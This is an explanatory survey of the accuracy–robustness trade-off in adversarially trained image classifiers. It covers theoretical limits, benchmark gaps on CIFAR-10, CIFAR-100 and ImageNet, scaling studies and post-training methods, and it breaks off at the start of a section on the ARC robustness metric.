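When classes overlap, even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that robust error also has a minimum, which is higher than the Bayes error. This limits robust accuracy but doesn't by itself create a trade-off, because a single classifier may reach both minimums. For example, if two equally common Gaussian classes have the same variance in every direction, the boundary halfway between their means is the best one with or without an adversary.

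Unequal variances can force a trade-off, as Kumano's formula for the robust weights showed. Under ℓ2 attacks, this happens exactly when the class means differ along at least two independent directions with different variances. The robust weights then have lower clean accuracy for any positive attack budget too small to cancel the difference between the means.

A difference in class sizes can also force a loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives both optimal rules for Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and a variance of 1 in every direction. If π is the share of inputs in the positive class, the best clean and robust classifiers predict "positive" when, respectively,

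$$x^\top\mu > \frac{q}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad x^\top\mu\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\Big) > \frac{q}{2}, \qquad q = \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

When the classes are equally common, q is zero and the rules agree. Suppose instead that 90% of inputs are positive, μ has length 1 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. The best clean classifier has 93.0% clean accuracy and 87.8% robust accuracy, while the best robust classifier has 91.1% and 90.1%. The attack makes each input less informative, so the robust classifier relies more on the fact that most inputs are positive.

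Some researchers have argued for much broader limits. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes several proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable. The proofs rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional distributions, a region with even a small share of the probability lies close to almost every point. If a classifier gets the inputs in such a region wrong, almost every input is close to one that it misclassifies.

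These proofs depend on how the data are distributed. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a very small part of the input space. Photographs plausibly meet this condition, since random pixel values almost never look like a dog. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) extends this work with conditions that guarantee a robust classifier for mixtures of Gaussian classes.

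In *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) claim that a trade-off is built into neural networks themselves. They derive an inequality, modelled on the uncertainty relation in quantum mechanics, in which the product of two spreads cannot fall below ½. The first is the spread of the inputs along some direction, adjusted for their correlation with the loss gradient. The second measures how strongly the loss responds to changes in that direction. Both are calculated with extra weight on inputs where the loss is high. But neither spread measures accuracy, and the inequality doesn't involve a perturbation budget. It also applies to a smoothed version of the perfect classifier for separated classes, so it cannot rule that classifier out.

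Even when overlapping classes force a loss, it can be tiny if the attack budget ε is small. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that the best robust boundary between two classes lies within a constant times √ε of the best clean one, or within a constant times ε if the clean boundary is smooth. The result holds for any norm, but it requires continuous probability densities, with one class becoming steadily more likely than the other as an input moves away from the boundary. It doesn't cover the model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the strong feature takes only two values.

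Moving the boundary a short distance reduces clean accuracy only slightly, because the two classes are almost equally likely there. With a smooth boundary, both the width of the relabelled strip and the difference in likelihood within it are at most proportional to ε, so this reduction shrinks roughly as ε². The two-feature Gaussian example from the previous section follows this pattern. The best robust classifier had about 14 points less clean accuracy than the best clean one at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, but only about 0.1 points less at 0.03. The theorem does not establish whether 8/255 is a small budget in this sense for CIFAR-10, because that depends on the unknown constant.

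Morris and colleagues allow the classifier to draw any boundary. They contrast this with a problem Preetum Nakkiran found, on which no *linear* classifier can have both low clean error and low robust error. Nakkiran took this to mean that robustness conflicts with simplicity, not with accuracy. However, a flexible classifier needs a lot of data, and Morris and colleagues' result for finite samples requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of values in each input.

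### When a robust classifier exists but nobody can learn it

Yang and colleagues' perfect classifier requires knowing every image that each class can produce, but they measured only the images in the collections. They acknowledge that these measurements do not prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on the full distribution. They expect very close images from different classes to be too rare to affect the test results.

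A more serious problem with using separation as evidence is that it shows that a robust classifier can exist for a given set of images, but not that anyone could learn it from examples. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 means that at least one of the 3,072 values differs by about 54 brightness steps, which is true of almost any two photographs, whatever they show. If someone shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the training images would still be separated, apart from near-duplicates. The same construction would then give a classifier that is accurate and robust on the shuffled training set but useless on new images.

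Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved that the two can come apart completely. They call their theorem "No Free Robustness". For any number of training examples n, it gives a family of two-class problems with these properties:

- Every problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
- A simple learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy.
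- Every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, averaged over the family and the possible training sets.

Each input in these problems has d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features. The first d − 1 features are each +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed rule φ assigns a label to every combination of them. The last feature is δφ, where δ is a small positive number, so its sign always equals the label. The family contains one problem for every possible rule φ.

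A linear classifier that uses only the sign of the last feature is always right on clean inputs, but an adversary with a budget of δ can set that feature to zero. A classifier built with knowledge of φ can ignore the last feature and use the signs of the others, which no perturbation smaller than 1 can reverse. A learner that isn't given φ must infer the label from the other features once the last is set to zero. If their combination of signs didn't appear in the training set, the examples give no information about its label, and any guess is right half the time.

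With 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, d is 23. The first 22 features have about 4.2 million (2²²) combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Even if the learner gets all of those right, its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. With a budget of 2δ, the adversary can reverse the last feature. A classifier that relies on this feature then has 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while a learner that ignores it gets about 50% on both. The learner therefore faces a severe trade-off, even though a perfect classifier exists.

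Prach and Lampert also proved a result in the other direction. Suppose all inputs have values between 0 and 1, and some classifier is perfectly robust at an ℓ∞ budget of δ. Then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ training examples are enough to reach 99% robust accuracy at a budget of δ/2 by giving each input the label of its nearest training example. To reach that accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, the formula gives about 10³⁷⁰⁰ images. This is a worst-case guarantee, and photographs, unlike the completely arbitrary rule φ, have regularities that a learner can exploit.

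They also looked for a milder version of the problem in real images, mostly using 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. This property lets them prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, called certified robust accuracy, here at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. On subsets of CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about five points, while longer training on the same images helped much less. One architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on the loss function. If each doubling kept adding five points, raising certified robust accuracy from 61.7% to 90% would take about fifty times as many images, but the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

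CIFAR-10 also seems to contain something like the small last feature. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Images without the first 512 of the 3,072 components kept only about 2% of their variance, but a naturally trained network still reached about 85% test accuracy on them. Images with only the first 16 components kept about 72% of their variance, but test accuracy was about 43%. On images with the first 16 components and those after the 512th, clean accuracy was 86% and certified robust accuracy was 35%. Directions with little variation carry a lot of information about the label, but an adversary can easily overwrite them.

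The networks of Yang and colleagues had the same difficulty with new images. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, their network had 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93% robust accuracy on the training images, but 83.51% and 43.51% on the test images. The network was therefore flexible enough to be accurate and robust on the images it had seen. The shortfall on test images could have come from the data or the training method, but the effect of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, suggests that at least part of it came from the method. When Yang and colleagues added dropout to TRADES at its strongest setting, robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy rose slightly.

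Extra data can remove the trade-off even without labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) analyses robust self-training in a linear model. An ordinary model first predicts labels for a large set of unlabelled inputs. The robust model then learns to match those predictions and to keep its own stable under the allowed changes. Its clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its clean error, so the trade-off in this setting comes entirely from having too little data.

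### Changing the definition of robustness

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the way adversarial training defines robust error. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of each label for an image x, and p_θ(y|x) the network's estimate. They write the usual robust error as

$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

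Here B(x) is the set of allowed perturbed images, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. This definition rewards local invariance, meaning output that stays the same throughout B(x). Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 for a photograph and 0.7 for a slightly blurrier version in B(x). A network that outputs exactly these probabilities still gets a penalty for the second one. The true probabilities therefore do not minimise the usual robust error.

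Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, compares the network with the true probabilities for the perturbed image:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

SCORE rewards local equivariance, meaning the output should change when the true probabilities change. A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero and the lowest possible clean error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

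Nobody knows the true probabilities for perturbed photographs, so Pang and colleagues could not train on SCORE directly. They proved that if a distance that obeys the triangle inequality replaces KL in both definitions, then

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \le R_{\text{SCORE}} \le R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

The constant C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Lowering the usual error therefore helps at first, but pushing it below C makes SCORE rise again, because the network becomes smoother than the truth. Plain distances trained poorly, so they used squared error, for which a similar bound holds. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack at 8/255:

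| Network and method | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | KL | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | Squared error, clipped | 82.80% | 49.63% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | KL | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | Squared error, clipped | 83.75% | 49.57% |
| WideResNet-28-10 with generated images | KL | 85.97% | 60.73% |
| WideResNet-28-10 with generated images | Squared error | 88.61% | 61.04% |

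The new loss improved both accuracies in every pair, but a trade-off remained. When Pang and colleagues reduced the weight on stability in the larger network from 4 to 2, clean accuracy rose from 87.89% to 89.28% and robust accuracy fell from 61.11% to 60.13%. They note that a trade-off can persist with limited data. SCORE also does not change how researchers measure robust accuracy. If the correct label is the same throughout B(x), counting wrong labels gives the same result under both definitions.

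If the most likely label changes within B(x), SCORE removes the trade-off by not counting the errors that attacks cause. In the numerical example based on the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the best clean classifier had a robust accuracy of about 0.6%. If it outputs the true probabilities, its SCORE is zero, because the attacked inputs look like members of the other class. Under attack, a user who needs the label of the original object would still get the wrong answer almost every time.

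Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, restrict the adversary instead. In one of their examples, a point of class A lies at (1, 1) and a point of class B at (2, 1). With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the adversary can move either point onto the other, so a classifier that labels both correctly cannot be robust at either. Their adversary must also stay in the point's Voronoi cell, the region closer to that data point than to any other:

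$$R(x) = \mathrm{Vor}(x) \cap B(x, \varepsilon)$$

In the example, neither point can now cross the line halfway between them. Because the cells never overlap, the nearest-neighbour classifier has perfect accuracy and robustness on the data at any budget. As the budget grows without limit, it becomes the only classifier that does, apart from how it labels points on the cell boundaries. At large budgets, the measure therefore tests whether a classifier agrees with the nearest neighbour in pixel distance, which is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. Kim and colleagues define the measure only for a fixed data set and do not address performance on new inputs. Adding photographs to the data set also shrinks the cells, which weakens the adversary.

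This restriction makes little difference at the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR-10. The distances Yang and colleagues measured are so large that no allowed perturbation brings a training image closer to one with a different label than to its original version.

### Sorting the claims

Much of the disagreement comes from researchers answering different questions. Their claims concern four possible causes of lost accuracy, each with a different remedy:

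| Cause | When it forces or produces a loss | What would remove the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Classes overlap, and the features that best separate them are easy to perturb, as in the models of Tsipras and colleagues and Kumano | Inputs that separate the classes better, or a smaller budget |
| Definition | The budget is large enough to change the true label, as in the striped intervals and the example of Kim and colleagues | A set of perturbations that preserves the label |
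| Sample size | A robust rule exists, but the examples do not reveal it, as in the theorem of Prach and Lampert | More examples, or prior knowledge of the task |
| Training method | A different procedure improves both accuracies on the same data, as dropout did for Yang and colleagues | A better procedure |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the definition of robustness is the least likely cause of the trade-off, since changes that small rarely alter what a person sees. Human vision also suggests that an accurate and robust classifier exists, as Prach and Lampert argue. The large gaps between training and test accuracy suggest that the causes are sample size and training methods, though nobody has ruled out that the data make a small trade-off unavoidable.

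## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost, and what reduces the cost?

If limited data and imperfect training methods cause most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, more data and better methods should reduce it, and they have. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in VanillaBench beats the Mądry network on both clean and robust accuracy. It is still less accurate on clean images than a good naturally trained classifier, though the size of the gap depends on which one is used for comparison.

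### The gap to naturally trained classifiers

Papers on robust training mostly compare a new method with earlier robust methods, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% can't tell whether the defence lowered it by two points or ten. Bunzel built VanillaBench to compare 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with naturally trained, or "vanilla", models. The robust models fall into four tracks, each defined by a dataset and a perturbation budget. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those of CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

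For each model, Bunzel subtracts a reference accuracy from the model's clean accuracy, so a negative gap means that the robust model is less accurate. One reference is the best result on Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. Another is the accuracy of a naturally trained network with the same architecture, or with a related one where nobody has published a figure for the same one. These are the mean gaps in percentage points:

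| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

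The gap to the best model is the clean accuracy a user gives up by choosing a typical robust classifier over the most accurate one available. It overstates the cost of adversarial training, because the most accurate classifiers also have better architectures, and some were trained on very large additional datasets. Comparing classifiers with the same architecture narrows the gap, by more than half on ImageNet.

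Comparing against a weaker natural model can also make the loss of accuracy look small. The average robust ImageNet model is 17.88 points behind the best natural model but only 9.48 behind the median one, because the accuracies on that leaderboard range from 38.1% to 91.0%. Comparing robust models with the best natural model of the same year barely changes the gap on CIFAR-10, where the best natural accuracy had already reached 99.37% in 2019 and has been 99.50% since 2020.

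The architecture-matched figures also have weaknesses. Of the 184 matches, 94 are proxies, which take the reference from a related architecture. All the ImageNet matches are exact, but only ten of the 38 on CIFAR-100 are. The proxy for the most robust CIFAR-100 model also looks wrong. That model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a listed gap of −20.21 points, which implies a reference of 95.34%. VanillaBench gives that figure for a WideResNet-40-8 on *CIFAR-10*. Its CIFAR-100 figure for a naturally trained WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%. If other proxies contain the same error, the CIFAR-100 mean of −17.47 points overstates the gap, and the mean of −13.96 from exact matches is the safer estimate, though it comes from only ten models.

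Even exact matches can differ in training data and recipe. About a quarter of the robust models in the two CIFAR ℓ∞ tracks were trained on additional data, which many of the matched natural networks did not have. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the natural accuracies from the original training recipes rather than later, improved ones. Both differences tend to make the loss in clean accuracy look smaller than it would be with equal data and equally modern training. Among the exact matches, a robust model has higher clean accuracy than its natural counterpart only on ImageNet, by 0.39 points.

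The averages also mix old methods with new ones. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, and the gap to the best natural model of the same year shrank from 25 points to under 14. In every track, the ten most robust models have a higher mean clean accuracy than the track as a whole (93.65% versus 87.49% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks). Across the leaderboard, the two accuracies tend to rise together because better methods have raised both. The trade-off appears when a researcher keeps the same method and changes how much weight it gives to robustness, as in the TRADES sweep. The newest models in VanillaBench date from 2024, so its gaps do not reflect later progress.

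In 2018, Dong Su and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers trained without any defence and found that smaller perturbations could generally fool the more accurate ones. This result is now mostly of historical interest, because undefended networks have almost no robust accuracy at today's standard perturbation budgets.

### More data and larger networks

Changing the weight on stability in TRADES moves a classifier along the frontier between clean and robust accuracy. A classifier is on this frontier if no available alternative is better on one accuracy without being worse on the other. A method that raises both accuracies moves the frontier itself.

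More training images and larger networks have improved the trade-off most. Generative models trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can produce millions more. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues note in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in six years, and that the leading models are often very large ones from industrial laboratories. They also found that additional computation improves adversarial training less than natural training.

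Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out how to divide a computing budget between the network and the data. They trained eight networks, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula to the loss on test images:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

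N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and training images. The constants come from the training runs, and B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The loss is the TRADES loss, which covers both clean and attacked images.

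The best way to divide computation between network size and dataset size depends on the quality of the generated images. With some of the best images, ten times as much computation is best used on a network about 3.6 times as large and a dataset about 2.7 times as large. With the worst, the factors are about 5.4 and 1.9, because adding more poor images helps little.

By this measure, the leading method of 2023 used too large a network and too few images. It reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with 267 million weights. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% robust and 93.11% clean accuracy with 79 million weights. A network trained entirely on generated images did about as well, with 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy. Their largest network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million images, reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust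 accuracy.

That is about 6.5 points more clean accuracy and almost 30 points more robust accuracy than the Mądry network. The boundary error fell from 43.10 points to 19.97. These results support the view that much of the original loss of accuracy came from too few training examples, although the networks, training losses and optimisation settings also changed over those years.

### A ceiling near 90%

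The fitted formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading AI chips. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation their best network needed, so the prediction extends far beyond the data behind it. A better training method could also change the formula's constants.

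Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong, and got about 64% of them right. Assuming people would correctly label every image the network got right, average human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The team also had GPT-4 label the images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers were right, or if one person was right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer showed their original class clearly. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In one example, an attack changed a photograph of a horse so much that people no longer labelled it "horse". Removing the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%.

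This weakens the assumption that a change of 8/255 doesn't alter the true label. The 727 images are about 7% of the test set. However, the study is small, and some of the images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The problem may also be specific to very robust networks. Earlier research found that images made to attack a robust network are more likely to fool people, perhaps because such an attack has to change something people can see.

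Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the same thing happens during training. If so, adversarial training would teach a network to attach the old label to some images that now show something else, which could lower its clean accuracy.

### Adjusting classifiers after training

A different approach combines a robust classifier with an accurate one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, take a weighted average of the probabilities that the two give to each class:

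$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{acc}}(x) + \alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x), \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Bai and colleagues found that many robust networks are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack, and their method relies on this difference. A naturally trained network is often extremely confident in the wrong answers that an attack produces, so they ignore its confidence and give its chosen class a probability of 1.

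Suppose α is 0.8 and the image shows a dog. Without an attack, the robust classifier gives "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.40, while the accurate one gives "dog" 1. The mixture gives "cat" 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36 and "dog" 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.52, so it correctly picks "dog" even though the robust classifier is wrong. Now suppose an attack makes the accurate classifier give "cat" 1, but the robust one still gives "dog" 0.70 and "cat" 0.20. The mixture gives "dog" 0.56 and "cat" 0.36, so it still picks "dog". The mixture always picks the robust classifier's top class when that class leads every other by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 here.

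MixedNUTS widens the difference between confident and hesitant answers before mixing. It transforms the robust classifier's scores with a formula that has three adjustable numbers, making large leads larger and small leads smaller. A search over 512 settings picks the values that let the accurate classifier correct the most mistakes while preserving a chosen share of the robust classifier's correct answers under attack, 98.5% on the CIFAR datasets and 99% on ImageNet. Neither network needs retraining. The results under an AutoAttack adapted to the mixture were:

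| Dataset | Accurate classifier (clean / robust) | Robust classifier (clean / robust) | Mixture (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.50% / 0% | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.38% / 0% | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| ImageNet | 86.18% / 0% | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

On every dataset, the mixture has higher clean accuracy than its robust component but lower robust accuracy. For each point of robust accuracy lost, it gains about nine points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 but only about 1.4 on CIFAR-10.

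In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, however, Bai and colleagues found that mixtures had higher robust accuracy than networks with similar clean accuracy trained at several TRADES settings. Training a TRADES network as large as the whole mixture did not close the gap. MixedNUTS therefore improves the trade-off for users who want both kinds of accuracy, but the robust classifier alone is still the better choice for those who care only about robust accuracy. Running two networks adds about 25% to the computation per image on CIFAR-10, where the robust network is much larger than the accurate one, and doubles it on ImageNet. Part of the mixtures' advantage comes from their accurate classifiers, which learned from large additional datasets.

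MeanSparse, another adjustment made after training, favours robust accuracy instead. It suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their average values. The most robust model in each VanillaBench track uses it. Comparing three of these entries with earlier leading networks of the same architecture gives an idea of its cost:

| Dataset and architecture | Earlier network (clean / robust) | MeanSparse network (clean / robust) |
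|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% / 73.71% | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 75.13% / 44.78% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.92% / 59.56% | 78.80% / 62.12% |

In each pair, robust accuracy is between 1.5 and 2.6 points higher and clean accuracy is only about 0.1 points lower, so these are still moves along the frontier. They don't narrow the gap to natural training, and the CIFAR-10 leader is still 5.9 points behind the best naturally trained model in clean accuracy.

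### New training objectives

The remaining methods change what a network is trained to do. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that requiring a network to put a clean image and its attacked version in the same class is too strict. As evidence, they trained networks with four different methods and found that all four tended to fail on the same CIFAR-10 images.

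The DUCAT method adds a "dummy" class for each real one, so a CIFAR-10 network has twenty outputs. During training, the label for a clean image of a dog puts most of its weight on "dog" and some on "dummy dog", while the label for an attacked image of a dog puts most on "dummy dog" and some on "dog". After training, if the network predicts "dummy dog", the system reports "dog". The network can therefore treat clean and attacked images differently and still give the right answer for both.

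With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, DUCAT appeared to raise clean accuracy by almost six points and robust accuracy by almost twelve. That would have been a huge shift of the frontier for such a small change. It did not survive a better test. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed that AutoAttack greatly overestimates the robustness of networks with dummy classes, and measured 29.52% where AutoAttack had given 58.61%:

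| Training method (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| With dummy classes, AutoAttack | 88.81% | 58.61% |
| With dummy classes, tailored attack | 88.81% | 29.52% |
| With RPAT, AutoAttack | 83.20% | 48.00% |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, DUCAT therefore gained 5.89 points of clean accuracy and lost at least 17 points of robust accuracy. Yu and colleagues also tested it in combination with two other training methods, and in both cases the dummy classes made the network less robust. A new defence that seems to improve both clean and robust accuracy by a wide margin needs to be tested with an attack designed for it before anyone can place it on the frontier.

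Wang and Liu (2025) claim much less for RPAT, in the last row. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, they compared an adversarially trained network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The outputs changed less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed, the opposite of what they expected. They conclude that the network has already learned, perhaps too well, to ignore perturbations on its failure cases, and that the problem is the position of the decision boundary. A simpler possible explanation is that these images lie close to the boundary to begin with, so a small change in output is enough to flip the predicted class.

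RPAT adds a term to the training loss that makes the outputs change evenly along the path from the clean image to the attacked one. If z is the list of class scores and Δ the perturbation, the term pushes the network towards

$$z\big(x+\tfrac12\Delta\big)-z(x) \;=\; z(x+\Delta)-z\big(x+\tfrac12\Delta\big)$$

Under this equation, half the perturbation should produce half the change in the network's outputs. A network whose outputs didn't change would also satisfy it, so the term penalises uneven change but does not by itself make the network respond more to perturbations. This fits the explanation that the boundary becomes smoother better than the explanation that networks respond too little to perturbations.

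The gains are small but fairly consistent. Wang and Liu added the term to four training methods on three datasets, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Both accuracies rose in 20 of the 24 comparisons, and in the other four, one accuracy rose and the other fell. The worst case was MART, a method that gives more weight to misclassified images. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.93% to 75.44%, while its robust accuracy rose by a third of a point. With a stronger starting method and a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, clean accuracy rose from 85.25% to 86.76% and robust accuracy from 54.78% to 54.97%. Wang and Liu also report the average of the two accuracies, but the average doesn't show that most of this last improvement was in clean accuracy. RPAT improves the trade-off by about a point, far less than additional data does.

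*Robust Alignment*, from 2026, develops the same idea. It builds a full training method on Wang and colleagues' finding that borderline images need only a tenth of the usual perturbation during training. The method also makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it differently, and attacks both. It trains the network so that its output on a blend of the two attacked copies matches the same blend of its outputs on the two copies before the attack. Wang and colleagues report that the method improves both clean and robust accuracy over four standard methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. As with RPAT, the networks are fairly small and learn without generated images, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain at the scale of the leaderboard's best models.

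### Starting from a pretrained network

Large vision models usually undergo natural training on a big general dataset, then adversarial fine-tuning. Leaving most of the original network unchanged during fine-tuning is another way to preserve clean accuracy. In their paper on sparse fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues adversarially trained an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B, an image transformer, on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly the training signal acted on each weight. The top 5% of the weights received 67.7% of the total signal.

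Setting those weights to zero in the finished network cut its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% of weights cut it only to 39.48%. Zeroing the selected weights also cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so they matter for both kinds of accuracy, although robust accuracy fell proportionally more.

Their method finds these weights in one pass through the training data and then updates only them. LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique, instead freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. On ViT-B, the sparse method had 3.04 points more clean accuracy than LoRA and 2.83 points more accuracy under PGD, with about a third fewer trainable weights. On Swin-B, another pretrained transformer, it was 3.35 points more accurate than LoRA under AutoAttack, with about the same clean accuracy. On ViT-B, it was also more robust than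 adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network under all four attacks they tried.

Freezing most of the weights saves memory, since the trainer keeps optimiser data only for the weights that change. It doesn't reduce the number of calculations, because finding each perturbation still requires repeated passes through the full network. The fully fine-tuned ViT-B reaches 85.04% clean accuracy and 43.60% under PGD, far behind the best CIFAR-10 networks, which are convolutional and trained on hundreds of millions of generated images.

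## How can accuracy and robustness be multiplied into one score?

Many training methods raise either clean or robust accuracy but lower the other, as MixedNUTS did, so two users can disagree about whether the change is an improvement. A combined score settles such cases by turning both measures into one number. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) proposed an early one in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*. It multiplies a classifier's accuracy by the average distance an adversary has to move an input to change the predicted label.

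### The oracle

Most definitions of an adversarial example require only that it be close to the original input and that the classifier label it differently. But if the change is too large, the new input may belong to another class, which would make a new label correct. Wang, Gao and Qi therefore add an oracle, the process that produces the task's true labels. The oracle is a person when the task is labeling photographs, and for detecting malicious PDF files it can be a sandbox, a virtual machine that opens each file and records what happens. A sandbox is too slow to check every file, so people use trained classifiers instead. In one experiment that Wang, Gao and Qi cite, an attacker evaded two such classifiers every time, using files that the sandbox confirmed were still malicious. The classifiers relied on superficial features, such as whether a file had a long comment section.

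If f₁ is the classifier and f₂ the oracle, an adversarial example for the input x is an input x′ with

$$f_1(x') \ne f_1(x), \qquad f_2(x') = f_2(x), \qquad d_2(x, x') < \delta_2$$

The distance d₂ measures how different two inputs are to the oracle. A person reading a handwritten digit ignores the background, so changes there add little to d₂. The threshold δ₂ is a small constant.

A classifier is strong-robust if it almost always gives the same label to two inputs that the oracle regards as close and labels alike:

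$$\mathbb{P}\big(f_1(x) = f_1(x') \;\big|\; f_2(x) = f_2(x'),\; d_2(x,x') < \delta_2\big) > 1 - \eta$$

Here η is small, and in the strictest version the probability is exactly 1. Strong-robustness is a form of prediction stability in which the oracle determines which perturbations count. Wang and colleagues point out that a constant classifier is therefore strong-robust but useless.

They also argue that a classifier, however accurate, cannot be strong-robust if it extracts even one feature that the oracle doesn't use, because an adversary can change that feature without affecting the oracle's label. Tsipras and colleagues described similar fragile features two years later, but the claim is too strong. The proof assumes that inputs far apart in the classifier's feature space get different labels. A network could extract any number of unnecessary features and still be strong-robust if it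 gave every input the same label. Robustness depends on how much those features affect the final decision.

### ARC and ARCA

Strong-robustness is a yes-or-no property, and ordinary neural networks don't have it. Wang and colleagues measure how far a classifier falls short with the Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers, or ARC:

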